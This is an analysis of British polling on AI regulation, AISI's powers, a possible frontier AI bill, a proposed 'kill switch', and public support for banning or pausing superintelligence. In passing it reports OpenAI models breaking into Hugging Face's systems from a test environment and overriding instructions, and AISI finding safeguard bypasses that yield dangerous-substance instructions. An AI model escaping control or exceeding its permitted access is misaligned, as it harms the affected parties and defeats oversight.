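| Power for government or regulators to stop a harmful AI product (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) | 88% "important" | Cannot stop a product or a model |
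| Four safety powers, including access to developers' safety information (same survey) | Over 75% "very important" | Sees what frontier developers agree to share |
| An independent regulator with enforcement powers (CIR Magazine, 2025) | 89% support | Is part of a ministry and enforces nothing |
| A duty on companies to test for harms before releasing products (Internet Watch Foundation, 2026) | 78% agree | Tests models itself, with the developer's consent |
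| Real powers for AISI "or similar" (Diffusion.Au, 2025) | 78% want them | Has no statutory powers |

The closest match is the power to get safety information from developers. AISI's work already depends on this information, but it has no legal right to it, as the 17-day gap in autumn 2026 showed. A minister who wanted to give AISI that right could fairly cite the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, although respondents were thinking about AI in general, not AISI.

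Elsewhere the fit is looser, because regulating a product is different from regulating a model. A frontier developer trains a model, and other companies then build products on it, such as a customer service chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. If a regulator withdraws the sorting program, the model keeps running in the other products. The researchers at the two institutes knew this. They chose their four powers with a future AI bill in mind, and they pointed out that British law did not require anyone to test foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build. But they gave respondents a definition of AI that covered any use of computers for complex tasks usually thought to need human reasoning, which would include a bank's loan-scoring program.

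A model can also do damage when there is no product. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did so from a test environment, so a power to take harmful products off the market would not have helped. The principle that AI should be "safe before sale", which Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute defends in *Great (public) expectations* (2025), would not have helped either, unless the law also required developers to make their internal tests safe. The Joint Committee did consider this kind of danger. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that the committee cited the July incident as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. The committee's proposed duty to submit powerful models to AISI goes further towards frontier regulation than anything respondents considered in the Ada Lovelace or Internet Watch Foundation polls.

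Supporters of a frontier bill can reply that anyone who wants the government to be able to stop a faulty chatbot would surely want it to be able to stop a model that could help to make a biological weapon. I find no strong reason in these polls to doubt that argument when it is applied to the power to block AI, but the majority for blocking frontier models may not be the same size as the majority for blocking AI in general.

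In ControlAI's October 2023 poll, 70% wanted the government to be able to prohibit a model's release, compared with the 88% who thought it important to be able to stop a harmful product. The scales and samples differ, but the mention of harm probably explains some of the gap. The argument is weaker for licensing, because someone might accept checks on finished products but still object to requiring a permit for research.

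People's concerns about particular uses of AI also support the case for a broad law over a narrow one. Three-quarters of the Ada Lovelace and Turing respondents had concerns about driverless cars, 63% about mental health chatbots and 59% about AI that assesses welfare claims. Fewer, 47%, had concerns about general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT, the closest item on the list to frontier AI. The researchers ran the survey in 2024, long before the Hugging Face break-in, and asked about everyday use of these models rather than loss of control. Even so, a law confined to a few frontier developers would not directly address several of the uses that worried people most.

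A witness made a similar complaint to the Joint Committee during its inquiry. The government had described the scope of its promised bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's", the witness said, according to Parliament's transcript. The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to manage the effects of systems such as ChatGPT.

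## The case against a frontier bill, and how ministers and industry read public opinion

The bill that this witness expected to be too narrow has never appeared. Opponents of a frontier law, including ministers, make four claims: existing regulators can control most AI where people use it, AISI can already test new models by asking developers for access, a British law would not bind American laboratories, and Britain could lose investment or early access to the best models if it imposed new duties. These claims are compatible with the polls. A minister can accept that 87% of people want developers to prove their systems safe and still doubt that an Act of Parliament would produce that proof.

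### How the promised bill receded

In January 2025 ministers still planned a targeted law for frontier developers and a statutory footing for AISI. When an MP asked that July whether the technology secretary would give AISI statutory powers, Feryal Clark, one of his ministers, replied on 18 July that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators. Under that approach, the medicines regulator oversees an AI tool that reads scans, and the financial regulator oversees one that approves loans. According to UK Parliament, her four-sentence answer did not mention AISI. It did not discuss a frontier law, but it did not rule one out either, since "most" leaves room for the exception that Labour's manifesto had promised for the most powerful models.

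Some observers still expected a bill. Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI*, a profile of Kanishka Narayan from just over a year after he entered Parliament, listed "a forthcoming AI Bill" among the matters facing his department. In December 2025 the technology minister effectively ruled out an overarching bill. A month later a peer asked for a timetable for the promised legislation on superintelligence. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* transcript, the minister replied that the government was taking a "proportionate, context-based approach" and empowering existing regulators, the same answer Clark had given about most AI systems.

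Narayan told the Commons much the same on 20 May 2026, when he listed AISI, a wider industry of companies that check AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use" (transcript in Westminster Brief). A new session of Parliament had just begun, and Mondaq does not expect another King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned laws, before late 2027. The timing makes a frontier bill less likely, though the government can introduce one without announcing it in a King's Speech.

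### Existing regulators and testing by consent

The argument for existing regulators is that they know their fields. One model might summarise medical notes in a hospital and contracts in a bank, and a mistake would have different consequences in each. A minister told the Lords on 16 June 2026 that sector regulators are "best placed to know what those risks are", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She also said that AISI got early access to models because developers respected it, and that it had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. An opponent of compulsion could add that a company which now sends engineers to talk to AISI might send lawyers instead if it were under a legal duty.

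Another peer drew the opposite conclusion from the same tests. The peer said that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards, including some that could let a user extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister did not dispute this account, and said the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on precautions. The voluntary system therefore gave British companies a useful warning, but nobody in Britain had a say over the release. Sector regulators can't easily fill that gap, because the risk of a model helping someone make a poison doesn't fall within any one sector.

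Developers can also withhold their consent. Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, Mondaq reports.

A peer told the Lords that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make its Mythos and Fable models unavailable to non-US citizens, and the minister confirmed that they were unavailable worldwide. A government can evidently stop a frontier model within hours if the developer is within its legal reach, but most of the leading developers are outside Britain's.

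### The "kill switch" and the reach of British law

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled the "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from attack, in early September 2026. Mondaq (2026) describes the proposed powers as a last resort that would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system that posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. Clement-Jones argued that the government lacked a clear statutory power to do this in an emergency, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026).

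The Cabinet Office rejected the idea on 11 September. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", it said, and blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. It also said that companies were responsible for making their products safe, and that officials were exploring whether the biggest risks needed further targeted measures. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) puts the argument more bluntly in its headline, where the superintelligences come from the United States.

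These objections mostly apply to a different proposal, though they may all be true. Clement-Jones was concerned with an emergency in Britain, such as a dangerous system running in a data centre in Slough, where a British order could work whatever happened in California. The order would be useless against a system attacking from servers abroad, and a capable system might copy itself elsewhere before officials acted. These limits make the power less useful, but they are only weak reasons to go without it. A better objection is that a shutdown could do damage, since hospitals and banks may depend on the same data centre.

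The futility argument is stronger against Alex Sobel's superintelligence ban, because its offences would cover only activities in the United Kingdom. Stan reports that the government refused to support that bill too and said it was not the right approach.

Des Browne, a former defence secretary, accepts that Britain cannot solve the problem alone. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, he proposes that Britain first ban developing superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states to ban it globally. He thinks all governments could agree in principle, because a technology nobody can control would strip every state of its sovereignty.

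That depends on governments believing that nobody could control a superintelligence. A government that expects to control one, and fears that a rival will build it first, has a reason to refuse a ban. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Browne can point to some support in the United States, the country that matters most, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban. But he doesn't explain how a British ban would change the minds of opponents of a ban there.

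Narayan gave another reason at Labour's autumn conference, arguing that Britain already had a ban in practice. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, he said that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build a superintelligence, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the likely result is a lawsuit from the owners, which a developer can avoid by buying licences.

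The picture agency Getty Images dropped its copyright claim over the training of an image generator after accepting that it had no evidence of training in the UK. If British copyright law can't easily reach training abroad, the supposed copyright ban would do no more than Sobel's bill to prevent an American superintelligence.

### What new duties might cost

The competitiveness argument starts from Britain's dependence on other countries' models. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that British companies need frontier models quickly, partly because defenders use them to find software flaws before attackers do. A developer that finds a medium-sized market troublesome can launch there later. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU,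 compared with the US.

Britain had no frontier law, so something else must have caused the 7%. Even if the EU's much broader AI Act caused the whole four-point difference between the EU and the UK, a narrow British law might delay fewer releases. But every release counts equally in these percentages. Compulsory testing would fall on the most capable models, the ones Smith most wants Britain to have early, and a few long delays to those could matter more than many short delays to other models.

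Andrea Miotti of ControlAI replies that targeted rules need not harm growth, because they would not apply to ordinary AI companies. That answer is fairly good for a firm that sells hospital software but weaker for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and does the kind of research that a licensing regime or a ban would cover. Google could move some of that work abroad. Browne argues from national security and does not discuss growth.

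Ministers cannot easily use the competitiveness argument and Narayan's copyright argument together. If nobody can lawfully train a frontier model in Britain, a law against training dangerous ones would drive away very little work. Yet the government wants some of this work. The five priorities of its £1.6 billion programme for "sovereign" AI, meaning technology that gives Britain leverage of its own, include new AI laboratories and model development.

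### What changed under Burnham

The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI was a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he became Prime Minister in July 2026. By September he had given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

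ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed a power by tabling its own AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Clement-Jones had also tried to amend. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the stated aim was to understand how AI-related security incidents happen and stop them recurring, and consultation and secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) would follow.

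Commentators disagree about how far the clause goes. Smith thinks it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and punish those that refused. A developer could fall under the clause because an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much smaller power, to gather information after an incident in which someone lost "oversight or control" of an AI agent. He thinks it is too weak because companies would not have to report near misses. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her.

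On Smith's reading, ministers would gain some of the compulsory access that AISI lacks, whereas on Miller's, AISI would still have to ask for access to a model before its launch. The government's stated aim fits Miller's reading better, but much could depend on the secondary legislation.

Burnham went further on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point", at which AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. AISI had warned him that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people could learn to oversee and control them. Burnham also acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026).

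Burnham's remedies were still mostly international and voluntary. 10 Downing Street announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and said the Budget had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing and cyber defences. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, under which people would keep control of AI, developers would report dangers quickly, and independent experts could check how developers manage risks. Those checks would need something like a right of access to models, but he asked companies for transparency and did not announce a law to require it. Browne would legislate at home before seeking a treaty, whereas Burnham is seeking an international agreement without a frontier bill.

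### Low trust as an obstacle to adoption

Campaigners treat public worry about AI as a request for legislation, but ministers and companies that want people to use more AI have reason to see it as an obstacle to adoption. Industry commissioned the Freshwater poll, but the fullest account of this view comes from the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the former Prime Minister's think tank. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) reports a survey of 3,727 UK adults that the institute conducted with Ipsos between 30 May and 4 June 2025.

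In that survey, 39% saw AI mainly as a risk to the economy, 20% saw it mainly as an opportunity, and about two-fifths gave neither answer. A larger share, 59%, saw a risk to national security. The most common barrier to using generative AI was a lack of trust in its content, which 38% named. Gilbert and Zandermann call this "a serious problem", because distrust slows the spread of useful AI and Labour's growth plans depend on people adopting it.

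People who use AI worry about it less. Among workers who had not used generative AI in the past year, 56% saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week. The gap in attitudes remained after the institute adjusted for age, income, education and other characteristics. Experience may reassure people, which would favour training and public engagement over new laws, but worried people may also avoid AI. Gilbert and Zandermann acknowledge that the relationship may be circular.

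They do not think persuasion alone will work. They want the government to test AI in public services and publish the benefits, train people, and hold events where the public can see AI in use. They call Britain's sector-by-sector approach "sound", but also want the government to close gaps in the law and strengthen sector regulators. They present these steps as additions to the government's plans for frontier safety, so a minister could not fairly cite them as opponents of a frontier bill.

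The 38% figure is easy to over-interpret. A person who avoids a chatbot because it invents facts has not expressed a view on whether AISI should test models for help with biological weapons, and a frontier law would do little to make the chatbot accurate. For opinion on regulation, Gilbert and Zandermann rely on the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, which campaigners for a broad law also cite. Both sides use its finding that laws and regulations would make 72% more comfortable with AI. Because the question was about comfort, the finding supports the Blair institute's argument at least as well as the campaigners'. The finding that 88% thought it important that the state could stop a harmful product is harder to reconcile with the view that the only problem is a lack of confidence.

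Gilbert and Zandermann also warn that misinformed fears can lead to needlessly restrictive laws. They cite Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Campaigners could use the same example, because that backlash followed an accident and they want compulsory testing to find the danger before an accident happens.

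## How support for a ban or a pause changes with the question

Britons' answers vary far more when pollsters ask whether advanced AI should be stopped than when they ask about regulating it. In January 2025, 60% of the people YouGov questioned for ControlAI supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. In September 2026, 18% of the people Opinium questioned for LBC said that development of the most powerful AI systems should stop altogether. The news about AI grew more frightening between the two polls, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. It would be surprising if support for a ban had fallen by more than two-thirds over that period, and the polls asked different questions, so their results don't establish a trend.

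A better explanation is that the polls measured different things. YouGov asked people whether they supported one proposal, while Opinium let people choose between several. The proposals also concerned different kinds of AI, since smarter-than-human AI is hypothetical and the most powerful AI systems already exist.

### The questions side by side

The evidence comes from five polls by three companies. YouGov carried out two for ControlAI, in October 2023 and January 2025. Public First, a research company, ran a survey of over 2,000 UK adults in 2024 with the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, according to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024). The survey finished before that year's general election campaign. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail.

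Public First polled on the subject again for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, in Britain, the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. The poll sampled more than 2,000 people in each country, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, and found support for a pause of between 45.1% and 50.8%, depending on the country (IRTAFAX, 2026). Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that Britain had the highest figure, 51%, which must be the 50.8% rounded up.

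Opinium's poll came out later that month in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

| Poll | What people considered | Answers on offer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov for ControlAI, October 2023 | Policy to prevent AI from acquiring superhuman capabilities | Support or oppose | 60% support |
| Same poll | A treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI | Support or oppose | 60% support |
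| Same poll | Policy to prevent AI from *rapidly* acquiring superhuman abilities | Support or oppose | 74% support |
| Same poll | Slowing the increase in AI capabilities | Support or oppose | 57% support, 24% oppose |
| Public First, 2024 (Dupont and colleagues) | A ban on new research into AI | Do it now, perhaps later, or a bad idea | 17% now, 40% bad idea |
| Same poll | The pace of advanced AI | Accelerate, keep the pace, or slow down | Over a third slow down |
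| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | Halting the quick development of superintelligence | Support or oppose | 73% support |
| Same poll | Prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment | Support or oppose | 75% support |
| Same poll | Prohibiting AI that could recursively improve itself | Support or oppose | 63% support |
| Same poll | Prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans | Support or oppose | 60% support |
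| Public First for Politico, September 2026 (Digi24) | AI is good enough now, so pause to reduce risks, or carry on for "significant benefits" | Pause, continue or don't know | 51% pause |
| Opinium for LBC, September 2026 | Development of the most powerful AI systems | Several, including a pause until stronger safeguards exist and a complete stop | 37% pause, 18% stop |

The YouGov wordings are ControlAI's summaries, and the Politico wording comes from a translated press report, so respondents may have read slightly different words. In ControlAI's results, small differences in wording changed the level of support.

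### Speed and danger in the wording

The best comparisons are within a single poll, because the same people answered each question within the same two days. In October 2023, 60% told YouGov that public policy should prevent AI from acquiring superhuman capabilities, and 74% said it should prevent AI from acquiring them *rapidly*. In January 2025, 60% favoured prohibiting smarter-than-human AI and 73% favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence. Both times, support was 13 or 14 points higher when the question mentioned speed.

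A person could reasonably accept superhuman AI that arrived over 50 years, with time for laws and jobs to adjust, but dread it arriving in five. But ControlAI opens its 2025 summary with the 73% figure, and a reader who misses the word "quick" will mistake it for support for a ban. In that poll, 60% supported an outright ban.

In another pair of questions from October 2023, 74% supported the government keeping AI from rapidly becoming superhuman, but only 57% supported it slowing the growth of AI capabilities. This gap is harder to explain as careful reasoning, because the two policies are nearly the same: the government would have to slow the growth of capabilities to keep AI from rapidly becoming superhuman. "Superhuman abilities" sounds like a threat, whereas "AI capabilities" might include a better spelling checker or a faster diagnosis. Respondents seem to have reacted more to what the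 question said AI would become than to what the government would have to do about it.

The type of measure may also affect who supports it. ControlAI reports that 69% of Leave voters and 60% of Remain voters supported the treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI, while support for a global watchdog was four points higher among Remain voters. Both measures would bind Britain to an international arrangement, so a general dislike of such arrangements can't explain both results. Perhaps a ban appeals to Leave voters more than supervision does, or perhaps the groups differ in age or something else that the published figures don't show.

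In January 2025, respondents' support for a ban varied across three kinds of AI. Support was highest, at 75%, for banning AI that could break out of its environment, a description that already implies its owners would lose control of it. A smaller share, 63%, wanted to ban AI that could "recursively self-improve", which means making itself better at making itself better. Support was lowest for banning AI smarter than humans, which describes only a level of ability.

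ControlAI's proposed ban would apply to AI that could escape, whether or not it ever did. In January 2025 that sounded like a precaution against future AI. But OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026, so the ban would have covered models that already existed. Some of the 75% who supported it might welcome that, though others may have thought they were banning something that didn't exist.

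### What people mean by "smarter than human"

A ban on superintelligence also means different things to different people, because they disagree about how far away it is. In Public First's 2024 survey, 20% thought somebody had already built an AI as smart as a human, and half of all respondents thought an AI would have to be capable of feeling emotions to be that smart. A person who believes human-level AI already exists would expect a ban on anything smarter to stop progress almost at once, while a person who thinks emotions are necessary might expect it to cover only a machine that nobody knows how to build, and could support it without giving anything up.

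Dupont and colleagues used a stricter definition than ControlAI's summary does: an AI "significantly more intelligent than any human". They found that 21% thought trying to create one was a good idea. The other 79% is not a measure of support for preventing it, because it includes people who had no opinion or thought the idea neither good nor bad, and because people can think a project foolish without wanting it banned. In the same survey, only 17% wanted an immediate ban on new AI research, but that ban would be much wider than one on superintelligence and would also stop research on AI that reads X-rays.

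People mostly expected bad outcomes from a superintelligence. Seventy per cent thought it would be used to create new weapons, and 38% thought it would actively seek to destroy human civilisation. Only about 27% expected it to accelerate economic growth radically, and 16% expected it to end war. Given those expectations, it isn't surprising that a majority support a ban when a pollster describes one, or that support is high in most questions that mention "superhuman" or "superintelligence".

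### One proposal, or several to choose from

If a poll asks only whether people support or oppose a proposal, everyone who prefers it to doing nothing counts as a supporter. When a poll offers several options, each person picks a favourite, so people who would tolerate a ban but prefer something milder pick the milder option. The same people can therefore produce different levels of support for a ban, and both results can be accurate.

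Suppose Opinium had asked its respondents only whether they supported or opposed stopping the most powerful AI. The 18% who chose a complete stop would presumably support it. Without the option of a pause, many of the 37% who chose one until stronger safeguards exist might decide that stopping was closer to their view than carrying on. If all of them did, support for stopping would be 55%. Acquiescence could then add a few points, bringing the result close to ControlAI's 60%.

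This shows that 18% and 60% are compatible, but it doesn't prove that the options caused the whole gap. The questions were also about different kinds of AI. ControlAI wants to forbid superintelligence while leaving most AI alone, so one of its supporters could favour its ban and reject both a stop and a pause on today's leading models. Some of the 45% of Opinium's respondents who chose neither a stop nor a pause may hold that view.

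Two polls on slowing down AI are a closer match. In October 2023, YouGov asked about slowing the increase in AI capabilities on its own, and 57% supported it. A few months later, Public First asked whether to accelerate advanced AI, develop it at about the current pace, or slow it down. More than a third chose the current pace, more than a third chose slowing down, and a small minority chose acceleration. The middle option probably drew some people who would otherwise have supported slowing down, although the polls also came from different companies and introduced their questions differently.

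Public First's question on banning AI research included another kind of middle option, which was to wait. Seventeen per cent wanted the ban now and 40% thought it a bad idea. Dupont and colleagues say that around half were open to a ban being necessary at some point. That half must include the 17%, or the answers would total more than 100%, so roughly a third of respondents were open to a ban later but did not want one yet. A yes-or-no question would force that third to pick a side. Depending on their choices, the same opinions could produce reported support for banning AI research of anywhere from 17% to about 50%.

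In 2024, 17% wanted an immediate ban on all new AI research, and in 2026, 18% wanted a complete stop to the development of only the most powerful systems. These proposals differ too much for the similarity between the figures to be meaningful.

Opinium's 18% also understates how many people would accept something close to a ban. A pause "until stronger safeguards are in place" has no end date, so it would be permanent if developers never produced the safeguards. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI similarly says that nobody should pursue superintelligence until developers can prove it safe. But the 37% who chose the pause may also include people who imagined a few months' delay, and Opinium's question didn't separate them from people who would accept an indefinite one.

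Public First's question for Politico gave people two options, each with a reason. They could say that AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce risks, or that development should continue for the sake of significant benefits. This is fairer than a question that mentions only danger, but the pause option combines two claims. Someone who wants a pause because AI is dangerous, but thinks today's AI is not nearly good enough, can choose that option only by agreeing that it is.

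The British result was 50.8%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, so the true figure could be between 48.6% and 53%. The poll therefore can't show whether a majority wanted a pause. *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (To Pontiki, 2026) calls the results across the six countries relative majorities, meaning more people chose the pause than any other answer. Digi24 calls them a majority, which the figures don't support.

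The share of people who wanted development to continue ranged from 30.6% to 39.8% across the countries polled. Leaving out those who didn't know would therefore raise the British share for a pause to between 56% and 62%, close to ControlAI's 60%. Among American respondents, 22% said they didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

Opinium's combined 55% for a pause or a stop is close to Public First's 51%, though the companies asked different questions. About half of British adults therefore probably wanted at least a temporary halt in September 2026. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) reports that Public First also found that 53% of Britons would accept falling behind in the technology race in return for safety.

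In Opinium's poll, 69% wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less, while 55% wanted a pause or a stop. At least 14% of respondents therefore wanted more regulation but neither a pause nor a stop. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) sums up a nine-country survey as a demand for "rules, not bans". Britain fits that description only if a pause counts as a rule. Britons were also gloomier than most of the Europeans in the survey, with 46% saying AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe.

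### Why 60% twice is not a trend

ControlAI's polls found 60% support for a ban in both October 2023 and January 2025, but the questions differed, so the matching figures don't show that support held steady. In 2023, one question was about the aim of public policy and another was about an international treaty. In 2025, YouGov asked about prohibiting AI that *could* become smarter than humans. A treaty needs other countries to agree, while a prohibition might apply to Britain alone, and some people would support one without the other.

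If support for a ban had grown by five points between the polls, but the 2025 wording had lowered the result by five points, both polls would have shown 60%. Support could equally have fallen while the new wording raised the result. Nobody can separate the two effects without asking one of the questions again in the same words.

Sampling error would leave some doubt even if the questions had been identical, and support might have risen and fallen back in the 15 months between the polls. The figures do support the more modest claim that, on two occasions, a clear majority agreed to some kind of prohibition when YouGov offered one.

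### Opinions on an unfamiliar subject

Question wording affects answers more when people have not thought about the subject before. Someone with a settled view on the death penalty will probably give the same answer however a pollster phrases the question, while someone who first hears of superintelligence during a survey has to form a view from the survey's wording.

In 2024, 40% of respondents told Public First that they had not known leading AI laboratories were trying to create a superintelligence. Only 31% were confident that they could explain how modern AI models worked. Many thought the models were best at maths and worst at sounding sympathetic, which Dupont and colleagues say was almost the reverse of the truth. The 40% figure is more than two years old, and the warnings of September 2026 have probably reduced the share, but the figure still applies to the period between ControlAI's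 two polls.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on attitudes to AI, mostly from Britain and America. It concludes that survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame the questions, whom they sample and when they ask. AI is also a "varied and shifting concept", so two people can answer the same question with different technologies in mind. The review still finds general public support for careful management and regulation of AI, which suggests that wording can greatly change the size of a majority without having created the underlying attitude.

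Many people are unsure even about more familiar questions. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) covers 37 countries, and in many of them about a fifth of adults or more were unsure how AI would affect jobs. People who had heard less about AI were generally more likely to be unsure. Pew's researchers think that opinion "may still be taking shape". Jobs are much easier to picture than an AI that improves itself, so at least as many people would probably be unsure about banning such an AI, if the poll let them say so.

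Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, thinks people have come to fear AI before gaining much experience of it. According to Magyar Nemzet, he pointed out that a third of respondents in the Politico poll had rarely or never used AI software. Their views may well change as they use it more, but that is a poor reason to dismiss them. People who have never flown can sensibly want aircraft inspected, and using a chatbot to write emails teaches people very little about whether a laboratory can control its next model.

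### Whether the summer of 2026 changed minds

Public First began its September fieldwork as current and former Anthropic employees were publicly warning that AI could kill everyone, and around the time the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. High support for a pause in the September polls could therefore reflect a lasting change, a brief scare, or an attitude people already held.

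Comparing answers to different questions can make opinion appear to move in either direction. ControlAI found 60% support for a ban and Politico later found 51% support for a pause, which would suggest that people had become less worried. Public First's surveys could suggest a sharp rise in alarm. In 2024, 24% put the chance of a superintelligence causing human extinction within 100 years above 10%, and in 2026 nearly two-thirds of Britons saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity. But a person who thinks the chance is 5% might well call that moderate, so the change of scale alone could account for much of the rise.

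Only a repeated question avoids this problem, and the published series with figures for Britain cover general attitudes to AI. To Thema Online's *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports one such series, from a study by King's College London and Responsible AI UK. The share of UK adults who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who thought the benefits were greater fell from 38% to 34%. If each survey had about 2,000 respondents, a four-point change is slightly more than chance would normally produce. The change averages about one and a half points a year, and the series ends a month before the Hugging Face break-in.

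Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found a larger decline in enthusiasm. The share of Britons who thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. The share who were excited by such products fell by eight points in a year, to 29%. Ipsos suggests that people may feel AI has not lived up to the hype. That is nearly the opposite of fearing that AI will become too powerful, and it gives people no particular reason to want superintelligence banned.

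Two reports from September 2026 suggest that Britons are becoming more worried. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about AI, and Ipsos (2026) reported that anxiety about technology in Britain had reached record levels. Both fit the idea that the summer's events made people more anxious, but neither headline is about a ban or a pause, and the Ipsos finding covers technology in general.

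Almost one in four adults told Opinium that the warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it, as did around a third of those aged 18 to 34. Priya Minhas of Opinium told LBC that the public was moving from curiosity to caution and that the warnings were "cutting through". But people often misjudge why they change a habit. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) had reported on 10 July, before the warnings, that 42% deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of concerns about privacy and security. Some people who were already limiting their use may have told Opinium that the warnings were the reason.

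Public attitudes to AI were therefore becoming less favourable before the summer, and worry seems to have grown by September. Whether more people wanted a ban or a pause is unknown, because the polls above include no question about either that was asked in the same words before and after the incidents. In January 2025, the month of ControlAI's second poll, Dreksler and colleagues called the shortage of good tracking studies a major gap. YouGov could still repeat the questions from ControlAI's poll, which would at least allow a comparison with opinion before the Hugging Face break-in.

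## Whether support survives costs and competing priorities

Most of the questions so far asked about regulation without mentioning any downside, but ministers fear that new duties could lose Britain investment or early access to the best models. When pollsters have presented slower AI development as the trade-off, large majorities have still chosen regulation. Support looks less secure when the trade-off is Britain falling behind other countries, and few people rank AI among the country's most important issues.

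### Regulation at the price of slower AI

Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over between 16 and 22 April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Asked to choose between two statements, 66% said AI companies should be closely regulated to minimise unintended harm, even if development and innovation slowed down, while 13% said the companies should be free to develop AI as fast as possible, even at the risk of unintended harm. The other 21% didn't know.

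YouGov had asked a similar question in its own research in September and December 2025. English, Posthofen and colleagues report that 78% of people in Britain thought it more important for governments to have effective regulations, even if these slowed AI down, while 8% thought it more important to let AI develop freely, even if that left the industry less regulated. Britain had the highest support for regulation of any country in the study.

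These questions test support better than asking people whether they back a proposal, because each option comes with a drawback. The King's version is fairer. In YouGov's, the stated drawback of free development is that the industry would be less regulated, which only restates the option. The word "effective" also makes the regulation option more appealing. These differences in wording may explain part of the 12-point gap between the polls, though more of the King's respondents were undecided.

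Mentioning a trade-off doesn't seem to have reduced support for regulation much. Late in 2025 YouGov also collected the answers for Diffusion.Au's survey, in which 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and the question, as reported, mentioned no trade-off. That is only seven points above YouGov's 78%, and the different wording could explain the whole gap. None of these figures comes from a survey that mentioned the trade-off to a random half of its sample, which would be a cleaner test.

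People who accept slower AI may not want it. Two King's College London directors disagree about this in the university's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Elena Simperl says the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but wants it done better, while Bobby Duffy says people's instinct is to move more carefully. The 66% figure is compatible with both views, because the question's "even if" wording measures only what people would tolerate.

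Many respondents may not have seen slower AI development as a drawback. In the same King's survey, 48% said they would rather avoid technologies based on AI, and 57% expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it created. To someone who holds those views, slower development is another reason to regulate. Among Diffusion.Au's respondents, 65% thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly.

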